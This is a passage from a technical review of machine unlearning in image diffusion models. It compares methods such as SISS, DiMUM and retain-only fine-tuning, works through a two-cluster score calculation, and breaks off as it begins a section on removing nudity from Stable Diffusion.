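E_q[log p(x | θ, c_f)] − λ Σ_i (F_i / 2)(θ_i − θ*_i)² + E_r[log p(x | θ, c)]

The first part trains the forgotten label c_f on the substitute images. The sum in the middle penalises changes to important weights, where F_i estimates how sensitive the model is to weight i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last part trains on images of the retained classes. The original model generates these images before the forgetting starts, so the owner needs none of the original data. Used alone, this part is retain-only fine-tuning on synthetic images.

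Heng and Soh removed the digit 0 from a generator trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the airplane class from diffusion models trained on two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They generated 500 images for the forgotten label and recorded the average probability that a classifier gave to that class.

| Model | Probability of forgotten class | Classifier entropy | FID on retained classes |
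|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original | 0.967 | 0.103 | – |
| MNIST, λ = 100 | 0.058 | 2.19 | – |
| CIFAR-10, original | 0.979 | 0.029 | 9.67 |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 10 | 0.156 | 1.47 | 9.08 |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 1 | 0.700 | 0.977 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 50 | 0.142 | 1.17 | 8.41 |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 100 | 0.235 | 1.07 | 8.33 |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 10, no generated images | 0.737 | 0.893 | 126 |
| STL-10, original | 0.987 | 0.042 | 14.5 |
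| STL-10, λ = 10 | 0.019 | 1.80 | 18.0 |

Training without the generated images of retained classes worsened the FID from 9.08 to 126, so the term that uses them is essential for preserving everything else. The small improvement in FID at λ = 10 is partly misleading, because the images became more realistic but less varied.

The result for λ = 1 is odd because a weaker penalty leaves the model freer to change and so should make forgetting easier, but the classifier still assigned a probability of 0.700 to airplanes. Heng and Soh remark that the images for λ = 1 and λ = 10 are hard to tell apart by eye. Perhaps the classifier, which was trained only on photographs, gives arbitrary answers to images that are mostly noise. If so, 0.156 is also an imprecise measure of how much of the class remains.

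For celebrities, Heng and Soh replaced noise with pictures of ordinary people so that the model would still produce something relevant to the prompt. The average probability that a face detector assigned to Brad Pitt fell from 0.606 to 0.075, and for Angelina Jolie from 0.738 to 0.077. Most faces scored close to zero, but a few scored high. The method worked less well on nudity, which many prompts evoke without naming. All these figures measure default output, so they don't show whether the weights could still produce the concept with help.

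### Old labels with retained images

Yuan and colleagues tested that by further training. Their method, DiMUM, starts from the observation that the retain loss "does not guarantee the erasure" of what the model learned from the omitted data. They therefore pair the old label with retained images, and minimise

β × L_u + L_r

where L_r is the usual loss on the retained pairs, L_u is the same loss on the new pairs and β balances the two. In their CIFAR-10 tests the new images came from the next class in the dataset's list, so the label "automobile" learned to produce birds.

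Yuan and colleagues argue that DiMUM can settle at a new minimum because both of its terms have the form of ordinary training loss. Some other methods raise the loss on the unwanted images, a process with no natural end point. Others train the old label towards the model's own output for a different label, while still using noisy pictures of the unwanted class as input. Yuan and colleagues argue that this target makes little sense when the picture has only slight noise, because the unwanted object is still plainly visible. With both kinds of method, the weights stay close to the original ones without settling at a new minimum, and further training on ordinary data can lead them back.

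To test this, they removed five CIFAR-10 classes, one at a time, using DiMUM and two earlier methods. SFRon raises the loss on the unwanted class, and SalUn redirects the label to another class. After the removal none of the models drew the unwanted class for its label, according to a classifier on 1,000 images. Yuan and colleagues then trained each model for 60,000 steps on the retained images alone and recorded the highest share of images in which the class reappeared:

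- SFRon, after 1,000 steps of removal: 99.6 to 100 per cent, depending on the class
- SalUn, after 20,000 steps: 18.7 to 81.3 per cent
- DiMUM, after 20,000 steps: 2.8 to 25.2 per cent

With 40,000 steps of DiMUM, the share stayed below 6 per cent for the three classes that had come back most easily.

This is the concept resurgence described earlier, and the further training that caused it is retain-only fine-tuning except for its starting point. Retain-only fine-tuning can therefore restore a removed class, which is worse than failing to remove it. SFRon had also badly damaged the retained classes, but repairing them brought the omitted class back, whereas repairing a pruned network did not. A likely reason is that pruning deletes weights permanently, while SFRon only moves them a short distance from values with which the model could still generate all ten classes.

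Yuan and colleagues repeated the test on a version of Stable Diffusion that draws 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles, redirecting prompts for Van Gogh's style to Abstractionism. The further training used images that the original model had generated from the retained prompts. After 2,000 steps of removal and up to 10,000 steps of further training, at most 2 per cent of DiMUM's images counted as Van Gogh, compared with 39 per cent for SalUn and 98 to 100 per cent for three other methods. This was a strict test, because an image counted if Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three guesses. DiMUM's protection requires more training time and, at some settings, reduces image quality. After 5,000 steps, a quarter of the 20,000 used to teach the model these styles, its FID on the retained images was 48.07, compared with 41.00 for SalUn (lower is better).

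## A diffusion model that loses one of two clusters of data

A generator without labels has a single distribution over everything it can produce, so training it on the retained data also makes the omitted kind of output less probable, as with the ten-digit generator earlier. In a diffusion model, the size of this effect depends on the amount of noise at each step. The effect can be calculated exactly for a small model that generates single numbers in two clusters.

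### How a diffusion model works

Training begins by adding noise to an example x_0:

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and t runs from 0 to 1. The noise schedule α_t falls from 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so the example is unchanged at t = 0 and almost pure noise at t = 1. When α_t is 0.04, the number −5.3 shrinks to −1.06 and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.98.

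The network estimates ε from x_t and t. Many different examples could have led to the same x_t, so under the squared-error loss given earlier its best answer is the average of all the values of ε that could have produced x_t, weighted by how likely each one is. That average gives the score of the noisy data:

score(x_t, t) = −(average of ε given x_t) / √(1 − α_t)

Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* that the training loss equals a weighted average of the squared error in the score over all noise levels, plus a constant that depends only on the data. A network that minimises the loss has therefore learned the score at every noise level.

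To generate a sample, the model draws x from a standard normal distribution at t = 1 and moves back to t = 0 in small steps of size δ:

x ← x + β_t δ · (x/2 + score(x, t)) + √(β_t δ) · z

Here β_t is the rate at which the noising process adds noise at time t, and z is a fresh standard normal draw. A deterministic version leaves out z and halves the score term. With an exact score and small enough steps, both versions reproduce the distribution of the training data. The sampler starts at high noise levels, so the score there determines roughly where a sample will end up, and the score at low noise determines the details.

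### The score of two clusters

Suppose half the training data come from a normal distribution centred at −5 and half from one centred at +5, both with variance 1. Adding noise keeps each cluster normal with variance 1, because the formula shrinks the original variance to α_t and adds 1 − α_t. The centres move to −m and +m, where m = 5√α_t. So m describes the noise level, falling from 5 without noise to nearly 0 when only noise is left.

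The score of a single normal cluster with variance 1 is the distance from x to its centre, with a sign that points towards the centre. The score of the mixture is a weighted average of the two:

score(x) = w₋(x) · (−m − x) + w₊(x) · (m − x)

w₊(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2mx)), and w₋(x) = 1 − w₊(x)

The weight w₊(x) is the probability that a noisy point at x came from the right-hand cluster.

The owner now removes the cluster at +5 and continues training on the cluster at −5. An ideal retrained reference model has the score −m − x everywhere. Subtracting this from the old score leaves

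old score − reference score = 2m · w₊(x)

This difference is what retain-only fine-tuning would have to remove. It matters to the loss only at places that noisy retained data reach.

Without noise, a typical retained point lies at x = −5. The removed cluster's weight there is 1/(1 + e^50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², so the old score and the reference score differ by about 2 × 10⁻²¹, and the loss on the retained data is practically the same under both models. With enough noise to move the centres to −1 and +1, the removed cluster's weight at x = −1 is 0.119. The old score there is 0.238 and the reference score is 0, so the loss now depends on whether the cluster is present.

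The table gives the same calculation for other noise levels. The third column is the squared difference between the two scores, averaged over all noisy retained points. The last column is the share of those points that fall beyond the centre of the removed cluster.

| Centres | Removed cluster's weight at the retained centre | Mean squared score difference | Retained points beyond the removed centre |
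|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 (no noise) | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.00002 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| ±4 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0016 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| ±3 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.037 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| ±2 | 0.0003 | 0.27 | 0.00003 |
| ±1 | 0.119 | 0.45 | 0.023 |
| ±0.5 | 0.378 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

At low noise, nearly all of the average comes from the few retained points that lie towards the middle. With the centres at ±1, the old model's loss on the retained data at that noise level is about 0.47, and the reference model's is 0.04. With the centres at ±4.9, the two losses differ by about one part in a million.

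### What fine-tuning can change

The following result is derived from these formulas, not from an experiment, and assumes a network that can set its score independently at every point and noise level. If trained for long enough on the cluster at −5, such a network would learn the reference score wherever noisy retained points are common and keep its old score where they almost never fall.

Under deterministic sampling, the old score pushes each sample away from zero, so the half that start positive end in the right-hand cluster. With the reference score, each sample keeps its distance from the centre of the retained cluster as that centre moves out to −5, so a sample that starts at +0.7 ends at −4.3.

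Suppose fine-tuning replaces the old score with the reference score at every noise level down to the one where the centres lie at ±1, and leaves the old score in place at lower levels. Samples reach that level normally distributed around −1. About 16 per cent of them are positive, and the old score moves those to the removed cluster at +5. This share falls to 2.3 per cent if the replacement continues down to the level where the centres lie at ±2, and to 0.13 per cent if it continues to ±3. With the random sampler, the shares are somewhat higher, at 22, 3.4 and 0.2 per cent. So fine-tuning can make the removed cluster very rare in the default output by changing the score only at high and middle noise levels.

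Fine-tuning never trains the score around +5 at low noise, however, because when the centres lie at ±4, only about 6 in 10¹⁶ retained points fall beyond +4. A tester can start in that region by taking a number from the removed cluster, adding a little noise and letting the model remove it, much as Lu and colleagues let a model complete a half-finished image. If the noisy number is 4 at that level, random sampling with the old score ends at about 5, with a standard deviation of 0.6. With the reference score it ends at about 1.4, with the same spread, which is typical of neither cluster. The fine-tuned model would therefore produce the removed cluster from this start, although its default output, sampled from pure noise, almost never includes that cluster and matches the reference.

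A real network behaves differently because it uses the same weights for every position and noise level, so correcting the high-noise score also shifts the low-noise score near +5. As with the airplanes, no retained example corrects that shift, and the formulas don't determine its size or direction. A real retrained network also has no training data near +5 at low noise, so its score there is an extrapolation and may not give 1.4 either.

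*ReTrack* (2025) makes a similar argument about removing chosen examples from diffusion models. The noisy training points are all made from retained examples, so training concentrates around those examples and the model changes little near the omitted data, even after many steps. The two-cluster calculation suggests that this claim is limited, because the regions around the retained and omitted data are separate at low noise but overlap at high noise, where fine-tuning on one changes the score in the other.

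Explicit unlearning also seems to depend on the noise level. In *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025), concentrating unlearning on the middle steps gave stable forgetting of single images and preserved quality better. That agrees with the table, where the score difference peaks at intermediate noise, although removing one image is a different problem from removing a cluster.

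The distance between the clusters also matters. If the original centres had been at −1 and +1, the retained data would overlap the removed cluster even without noise, and fine-tuning could correct the score almost everywhere that cluster had been. Fine-tuning should therefore remove an omitted concept more easily if it closely resembles the retained data than if it is isolated.

### Why the score alone misses proportions

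The near-zero difference in the first row of the table is an instance of a known weakness of score matching, which fits a model by comparing its score with that of the data. Score matching minimises the Fisher divergence:

J = ½ × average over the data of (data score − model score)²

Score matching is popular because the score, which is the slope of the log-probability, does not depend on the constant that makes a distribution's probabilities add up to 1. That constant often takes too much computation to find. But calculating how much higher one peak is than another requires adding up the slopes along a path between them, and if there are no data on that path, the slopes there are unknown. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes score matching as "completely blind" to the relative mass of two fully separated components. As a workaround, it suggests finding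 the clusters first, fitting a model to each, and weighting the models by the number of examples in each cluster.

Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, analyse the case in the example above, in which the data come from one normal cluster and the model has two. They prove that the Fisher divergence goes to zero as the clusters move apart, whatever the proportions in the model. In their numerical example, the divergence is 0.000000055 for a model that splits its probability equally between the two clusters, and only 0.0000016 for a model that puts 99.9 per cent of its probability in the cluster missing from the data. For centres at ±5 with equal proportions, the formula gives about 0.00001, half the mean squared difference in the table.

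When the data contain both clusters, the Fisher divergence also barely depends on their proportions. *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang, Barber and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two mixtures of normal distributions centred at −5 and +5, with variance 1. One mixture puts 0.2 of its probability in the left cluster and the other puts 0.8 there. Their scores differ only around x = 0, where there are almost no data. By the mixture formula, the difference is 6 at x = 0 and less than 0.002 at x = 1. When Zhang and colleagues varied the proportion in one mixture and kept the other at 0.2, the Fisher divergence stayed practically zero.

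With normal clusters this is a numerical problem, because a normal distribution is positive everywhere and the divergence is exactly zero only when the two mixtures are the same. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the data occupy regions with nothing between them, the divergence can be exactly zero for different distributions, so no amount of data or precision helps. They propose mixing both distributions with a third, broad one that covers the gap. They note that adding noise to the data also helps, but that the blindness returns as the noise shrinks towards zero.

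### How intermediate noise restores the proportions

Diffusion models nevertheless often generate clusters in roughly the right proportions. Dennehy and colleagues attribute this to the noise levels at which the clusters overlap. At these levels, the score depends on the proportions in regions with plenty of data, which the network learns from, even though adding noise can't add information about the proportions to the samples. They show that, for suitable mixtures, an estimate of the proportion based on a slightly inaccurate score at an intermediate noise level can be more accurate than any estimate based on an equally inaccurate score without noise.

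They measure the effect with a sensitivity index. If γ* is the true proportion of one cluster and γ is another candidate, the index is

L(γ*) = smallest value, over all γ, of (diffusion loss between the two mixtures) / (γ − γ*)²

The diffusion loss is the squared score difference averaged over the noise levels. By definition, the squared error in the proportion is at most the diffusion loss divided by the index, so if the index is large, a well-trained model must get the proportions about right. For two normal clusters 9 units apart, the paper's text gives an index of at least 0.37 for every true proportion, but a figure caption gives 0.27. The squared error is at most about 2.7 times the loss if the index is 0.37, and 3.7 times if it is 0.27.

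The theorem behind this covers two normal clusters with the same variance in every direction, in any number of dimensions, and a schedule in which β_t rises linearly from zero. The true proportion must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the candidate proportions must stay a fixed distance from both 0 and 1. As the true proportion approaches 0, the guaranteed sensitivity also falls to 0, so the theorem gives no guarantee when a cluster is removed completely. However, the proof contains an exact formula for the score difference that still holds at a proportion of 0 and agrees with the calculation above.

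Luo and Hashemi (2026), in *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression*, give a more direct way to handle complete removal. They study data in which each point follows one of two opposite linear rules, which for fixed inputs gives two clusters like those in the example. At any single noise level, the signal about the clusters' proportions vanishes as the clusters move apart. But the score-matching loss summed over all noise levels, with a suitable weighting, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and model minus the divergence that remains at the highest noise level, which is close to zero if the final noise is strong.

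In the two-cluster example, the divergence between the retained data and a model that gives the removed cluster a share γ is very nearly −log(1 − γ), however far apart the clusters are. For the old model, where γ is one half, the divergence is 0.69. The total signal in the retained data is therefore substantial, even though almost none of it is at low noise. The divergence shrinks as the removed cluster becomes rarer, and is only 0.01 at a share of 1 per cent. Removing the last traces of the cluster therefore reduces the loss much less than removing the first half did.

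Training and sampling can also spend too little time at the informative noise levels. Most of Dennehy and colleagues' experiments use a linear schedule with α_t = e^(−10t²), so centres that begin at ±5 lie between ±3 and ±0.2 for t between 0.32 and 0.80. Nearly half of the randomly chosen training times fall in this range, where the mean squared difference in the example is above 0.03. A schedule that passes through the range quickly lowers the index. When Dennehy and colleagues tested such schedules on normal clusters, with the exact score and only 100 sampling steps, the recovered proportions became more biased and more variable, while the positions and shapes of the clusters stayed accurate.

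They saw the same with handwritten digits. They compressed images of ones and eights into 12 numbers each and trained diffusion models on a mixture with 40 per cent ones. They then used a classifier to measure the proportion of ones among the generated digits. With the linear schedule, it was within 1 per cent of the true proportion. With a schedule that reduced the index tenfold, the relative error was 31 per cent, although the digits looked about as good. By analogy, a fine-tuning run on such a schedule would get a weaker signal that a cluster is missing, but these experiments don't test that.

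Other work suggests that score-trained models can still hold the wrong proportions at low noise. In *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026) train networks that output the log-probability at each noise level, up to a constant, instead of the score. They report that score-based training of such networks misrepresents the proportions of separate regions. They add a second loss that trains the network to classify samples by noise level, which is sensitive to the proportions because it depends on the probabilities themselves as well as their slopes. This is probably compatible with Dennehy and colleagues' result, because a sampler takes its proportions from the high noise levels it passes through first, while reading the log-probability directly at low noise skips those levels. In the two-cluster example, a fine-tuned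 model could generate hardly any numbers near +5 and still have a low-noise score consistent with a full-sized cluster there.

These results all concern whether a loss identifies the right proportions, not what happens when fine-tuning starts from an old model. In fine-tuning, the number of steps, the learning rate and the shared weights determine how much of the available signal the network uses. Only measurements on trained networks, such as those Alberti and colleagues made on photographs of faces, can show how much that is.

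## Deleting single faces and whole classes from image diffusion models

Experiments on trained image models seem to disagree about retain-only fine-tuning. Alberti and colleagues used it to delete one face at a time from a model of celebrity portraits, and afterwards the model restored each face as well as before. *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (Panda, Varun and colleagues, 2025) reports that one epoch of retain-only fine-tuning removed most of a class and did better than every other method in the paper's main comparison. Both experiments use unconditional models, which take no label or prompt, so the missing-label problem doesn't arise. The experiments differ in how much data they delete, how long they train and how they test the result.

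### One face among 30,000

Alberti and colleagues used a public diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 portraits. They picked six faces at random and deleted each one separately by fine-tuning the model for 60 steps on batches of 64 images.

To test whether the face is gone, the tester mixes the deleted portrait with noise up to step 250 of 1,000, lets the model remove the noise, and compares the result with the original using SSCD, a similarity score from a network that detects copied images. The score is close to 1 for a copy. With the linear noise schedule that such models usually have, the mixture at step 250 is 0.72 times the portrait plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.69, so the pose, colours and rough features survive and the model fills in the rest. Counting copies of the face among the model's ordinary samples would not have worked, because a model that reproduced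 every training face equally often would draw a given one about once in 30,000 samples.

| Method | Similarity to the deleted face | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 30.3 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 0.87 | 19.6 |
| SISS | 0.36 | 25.1 |
| SISS, two-pass version | 0.32 | 20.1 |
| EraseDiff | 0.19 | 117.8 |
| Gradient ascent on the face | 0.02 | 334.3 |

The paper proposes SISS. EraseDiff trains the model to predict random noise for the unwanted image, and gradient ascent raises the model's loss on that image. Both methods lowered similarity to the unwanted image mainly by ruining the model, as their FIDs show.

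Retain-only fine-tuning changed the model enough to improve its FID by more than ten points, but it made the face it was meant to remove slightly more probable. The face's negative log-likelihood (lower means more probable) fell from 1.257 to 1.240.

*ReTrack* repeated the test with ten faces and 40 steps, and the similarity went from 0.88 to 0.89. With ten single images from CIFAR-10 and 60 steps, it went from 0.54 to 0.55. The two papers agree on similarity but not on image quality, because in *ReTrack* the FID got worse, from 18.0 to 22.2 on the portraits and from 5.3 to 8.8 on CIFAR-10. Both papers started from the same published portrait model but report FIDs of 30.3 and 18.0 for it, so they must have measured FID differently. It is therefore unclear whether this brief training improves the images.

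Neither paper includes a portrait model retrained without the deleted face, so the restoring test has no reference. Alberti and colleagues define success as a model that no longer generates the deleted images unless it could have generalised to them from the rest. A model trained on the 29,999 other portraits might restore a half-visible face quite well, so some of the 0.87 could come from general skill with faces. If so, a retrained model would score well above SISS's 0.36.

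*Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* points out that a blurred image also gets a low similarity score, without showing any useful forgetting. On the same six faces, the restored images scored 6.1 for visual appeal on an automatic rating after retain-only fine-tuning and 4.1 after SISS. The paper also reports a test that starts from step 500, where the portrait is scaled by only 0.28 and the noise is much stronger. The similarity after retain-only fine-tuning was then 0.73. The paper gives no score for the original model at that step, so the lower figure may reflect only the extra noise.

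### The weight of the deleted images

Alberti and colleagues rewrite the retain-only loss in a way that shows how weak its effect on a single image must be. Suppose the dataset has n images and the owner deletes k of them. The summed loss over the retained images is the sum over all the images minus the sum over the deleted ones. Dividing by n − k, and writing each sum as an average times a count, gives

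L_retained = n/(n − k) × L_all − k/(n − k) × L_deleted

where each L is an average loss. As in the linear model, the first fine-tuning step after a completed original training raises the loss on the deleted images, and the formula gives the exact weight, k/(n − k). For one face in 30,000 the weight is 1/29,999. For a CIFAR-10 class it is 5,000/45,000, or 1/9.

Sixty steps with 64 images each use 3,840 images, about 13 per cent of the portraits. If the owner had kept the face in the dataset and continued the original training for 60 steps, the run would have missed the face 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, continued training would have been the same as fine-tuning without the face. So there was little reason to expect the deletion to have any effect after 60 steps, whatever the model had stored.

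SISS increases the weight of the second term. Its loss is equivalent to

L_retained − s × k/(n − k) × L_deleted

and s = 0 gives retain-only fine-tuning. Alberti and colleagues adjust s during training so that the gradient from the deleted face is about a tenth as large as the gradient that preserves the rest. If the two average gradients were similar in size to begin with, that would mean multiplying the natural weight by about 3,000. The drop in similarity from 0.87 to 0.36 in the same 60 steps therefore fits the idea that the natural weight was too small. It also makes SISS explicit unlearning, and the owner must still possess the image.

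The "importance sampled" in Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores (SISS) refers to a way of saving computation. The two-pass version runs the network once on a noisy retained image and once on a noisy deleted one. SISS draws one noisy image, from either source with equal probability, and reweights it so that it counts towards both terms. The mixing proportion should not affect the average gradient in theory, but it did affect the results. Drawing only from retained images gave the same 0.87 as retain-only fine-tuning, while drawing only from the deleted face ruined the model's image quality, with an FID of 327.8. Alberti and colleagues suspect that the gradients vary too much from draw to draw, but they do not test this.

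*ReTrack* uses a remedy that comes close to testing its claim, described earlier, that training on retained images barely reaches the region around the deleted one. It adds noise to the deleted image and trains the model to restore it to the ten most similar retained images, weighting each by how likely it is to have produced that noisy image. The ideal answer for any given noisy image is nearly the same as in retain-only fine-tuning, an average over the retained images that could have led to it. Only the choice of noisy images differs, though the method keeps some ordinary training on retained data to protect quality. The similarity fell to 0.41 on portraits and 0.37 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.89 and 0.55 for retain-only fine-tuning over the same number of steps. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of training in that region from the effect of giving it more weight, because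 every step now also involves the deleted image.

### A T-shirt among the digits

Alberti and colleagues also tested one model both by ordinary sampling and by how it treats the deleted image itself. They added copies of one T-shirt picture to the MNIST digits until the copies made up 1 per cent of the data, and trained an unconditional diffusion model on the mixture for 117,500 steps. The T-shirt appeared in 0.74 per cent of the model's samples. They then fine-tuned the model for 300 steps on the digits alone.

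| Model | T-shirts among samples | Negative log-likelihood of the T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74% | 1.00 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 0.04% | 1.19 |
| Retrained without the T-shirt | 0% | 6.17 |
| SISS | 0% | 8.09 |

In the default output, retain-only fine-tuning cut the number of T-shirts by about 95 per cent, from roughly 227 to 12 in a batch of 30,720 samples. However, the likelihood of the picture stayed close to its original value and far from its value under the retrained model.

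These results are compatible because making a picture rarer barely changes its likelihood per pixel, which is how researchers usually report image likelihoods. If a model draws a picture 18 times less often but still reproduces it just as accurately, the logarithm of the picture's probability falls by log 18, or 2.9. Spread over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is less than 0.01. The retrained model's value is much higher because it never learned the T-shirt's appearance. Retain-only fine-tuning made the T-shirt rare but left most of the stored picture in place, as the two-cluster calculation predicts for an isolated item. SISS also missed the retrained model's value, overshooting it at 8.09.

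*ReTrack* ran the same test on the same trained model with only 50 steps, and the share of T-shirts fell from 0.83 to 0.36 per cent, a 56 per cent reduction. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.29 percentage points over ten runs. Together the two papers suggest that T-shirts become gradually rarer with more training, although neither reports an experiment that varies only the length of retain-only fine-tuning.

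The T-shirt and portrait experiments also differed in learning rate, which Alberti and colleagues set at 0.0001 for the digit model and 0.000005 for the portrait model. They used Adam, whose steps are about the size of the learning rate, so with five times as many steps and a learning rate twenty times as high, the digit model's weights could move up to a hundred times as far as the portrait model's.

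### Memorised images in Stable Diffusion

In their third experiment, Alberti and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4, the text-to-image model from the earlier section on labels, and 45 prompts for which it reproduces a particular training image. With the prompt fixed, the model behaves like an unconditional one. Each prompt has only one training image, so they had to make their own retained data. They generated 128 images per prompt and used a clustering algorithm to separate the memorised images from the others. Many prompts produced only the memorised image, so they changed a few words or characters in those prompts until some of the images came out different.

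A run counted as a success if none of 16 final samples was the memorised image and an automatic quality score never fell below 0.35. Retain-only fine-tuning preserved quality but succeeded noticeably less often than SISS, which succeeded on almost 90 per cent of the prompts. The improvement from retain-only fine-tuning also transferred poorly from the altered prompts to the originals.

This result weakens the argument from weight. The memorised images must have made up a large part of many of these small datasets, so k/(n − k) was far larger than for a single portrait, and the test sampled from pure noise. Retain-only fine-tuning still did worse. The test's criterion is strict but noisy. A model that still produces the memorised image 5 per cent of the time would pass a 16-sample test about 44 per cent of the time, while one that produces it 20 per cent of the time would pass only 3 per cent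 of the time.

### Whole classes in one epoch

Panda and colleagues deleted classes from unconditional diffusion models of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and tinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. They fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the retained data, then generated 5,000 images and used a classifier to count those of the unwanted class. Their removal score is the percentage by which this count fell from the original model's. They also discarded the generated images of the unwanted class and computed an FID between the rest and the retained data.

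The comparison below includes the paper's own method, Variational Diffusion Unlearning (VDU), which raises the loss on the deleted class and penalises large changes to the weights.

| Deleted class | Removal, retain-only fine-tuning | FID | Removal, VDU | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 1 | 90.07% | 5.90 | 75.06% | 14.43 |
| MNIST, digit 8 | 94.29% | 6.15 | 68.96% | 38.20 |
| CIFAR-10, automobile | 88.01% | 9.02 | 60.87% | 30.86 |
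| CIFAR-10, ship | 92.86% | 10.74 | 71.63% | 24.46 |
| tinyImageNet, fish | 82.56% | 13.75 | 58.75% | 29.92 |
| tinyImageNet, butcher shop | 83.37% | 16.82 | 66.67% | 24.17 |

Retain-only fine-tuning had the highest removal and the lowest FID in every row. The comparison included three earlier methods, Selective Amnesia, SalUn and ESD (which trains the model away from its own predictions for the unwanted concept). Panda and colleagues therefore call retain-only fine-tuning the optimal technique for an owner who has the retained data.

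The ranking is less impressive than it looks, because only the baseline had the retained data. Panda and colleagues were studying owners who no longer have those data, so they removed the parts of the other methods that use them. Heng and Soh's figures showed that Selective Amnesia is much weaker without its generated images of retained classes. In a further test, each method got one more epoch of training on 50 retained images per class. VDU then removed 89 per cent of the digit 1s with an FID of 7.46, almost level with retain-only fine-tuning, but it removed only 63 per cent of the tinyImageNet fish.

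The method did nearly as well at removing features shared by many people in a dataset. On CelebA, a larger collection of celebrity photographs, it removed 84 per cent of hats, 87 per cent of eyeglasses and 86 per cent of fringes in one epoch. SalUn and ESD removed slightly more eyeglasses, about 90 per cent, but with FIDs above 275.

The removal was still incomplete. If the original CIFAR-10 model drew its ten classes equally often, 5,000 samples would contain about 500 automobiles, and an 88 per cent reduction would leave about 60. Some of these may be trucks that the classifier mistook for automobiles, since it is right only 92 per cent of the time. Panda and colleagues did not retrain a model without the class, so we can't tell how many automobiles the classifier would count in such a model's samples.

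### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when both groups' results are put on the same scale. The T-shirt experiment scores 95 per cent on the removal measure of Panda and colleagues, just above the top of their range. So in both papers, retain-only fine-tuning removes most of an omitted class or a heavily repeated image when researchers sample freely. The face experiment is the exception, and it is also the only one that starts the model next to the deleted image.

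The T-shirt model is the only direct evidence here that the choice of test matters. After fine-tuning, it rarely generates T-shirts when sampled, yet the likelihood it assigns to them has barely changed. Panda and colleagues did not test whether their fine-tuned models could restore a noisy automobile, though the two-cluster calculation suggests they could at low noise. Even a successful restoration would mean little without a retrained model for comparison, because any good image model could use what is still visible of the automobile.

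The size of the deletion is a weaker explanation than the formula suggests. None of these papers varies k while keeping the model, the training and the test fixed, so the nearest comparison is between datasets. A tinyImageNet class has 500 of the 100,000 images, so its weight is 1/199, about a twentieth of the weight of a CIFAR-10 class. In the simple ten-digit generator described earlier, the logarithm of a class's probability falls at a rate proportional to that probability, so a class with a share of 0.5 per cent should fade about 20 times more slowly than one with 10 per cent. But the tinyImageNet classes lost 83 per cent of their samples in one epoch, nearly as much as the CIFAR-10 classes. The tinyImageNet epoch was only about twice as long, which is not enough to make up for a 20-fold difference in speed.

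Counting error may explain part of this. With 200 classes, 5,000 samples contain only about 25 fish, so the score depends on a drop from about 25 images to about 4, averaged over three runs. The learning rate, which Panda and colleagues do not report for this baseline, could also matter. A network also shares its weights among all its outputs, so when the new data has no examples of a rare class, the network may lose that class faster than the simple generator would.

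The size argument is much stronger for a single face, because deleting it changes so few batches. But even strong evidence from deleting a whole class would not show what happens to one portrait after a long run. Alberti and colleagues stopped at 60 steps, while one epoch on the remaining 29,999 portraits would take about 470 at their batch size. Fine-tuning for many epochs on those portraits, then applying the restoring test to both that model and a retrained one, would show whether the face eventually fades.

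### How quickly removed classes return

*UNO* applied the relearning test described at the start, but not to models that had gone through retain-only fine-tuning alone. They had gone through the paper's own removal method, which uses the deleted images. It adds to the retained loss a penalty on the alignment between two gradients:

L = L_retained + β × cos²(angle between the retained gradient and the deleted gradient)

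The penalty pushes the model towards weights where improving it on the retained images neither improves nor worsens it on the deleted ones. Without the penalty (β = 0), the method becomes retain-only training, which *UNO* says takes too many steps to be practical. A variant alternates the penalized update with one that removes the retained gradient's component along the deleted gradient.

On MNIST, the altered model relearned the deleted class more slowly than the retrained model. On CelebA, where the deleted class was male faces, it relearned faster than the retrained model, which *UNO* takes as a sign that it still encoded the deleted data. Both experiments used variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator, so the results may not carry over to diffusion models.

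The speed of the CelebA removal also suggests that the method redirected the model's output rather than erasing what the model had learned about male faces. After 200 epochs of original training, about 29 per cent of the generated faces were male, and the method brought that share to zero within five updates. The altered images support this reading. Random inputs that had produced men now produced similar faces with female features, and faces with few male features hardly changed.

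*UNO* counts the slow return on MNIST as successful removal, but the altered model went past the retrained model on that dataset, as SISS did with the T-shirt.

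## Stable Diffusion and the removal of nudity

Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, tried to remove nudity by training version 2 from scratch on images it had filtered for adult content. Outside researchers instead altered the finished version 1.4, which was released before that filtering. Retain-only fine-tuning, which continues training an altered model on harmless images, often brings the erased concept back.

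### The versions and their filters

Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company removed adult content with a classifier made by LAION, the organisation behind the collection. The classifier gives each image a punsafe score, which estimates the probability that the image is unsafe, and the developer discards images that score above a chosen threshold.

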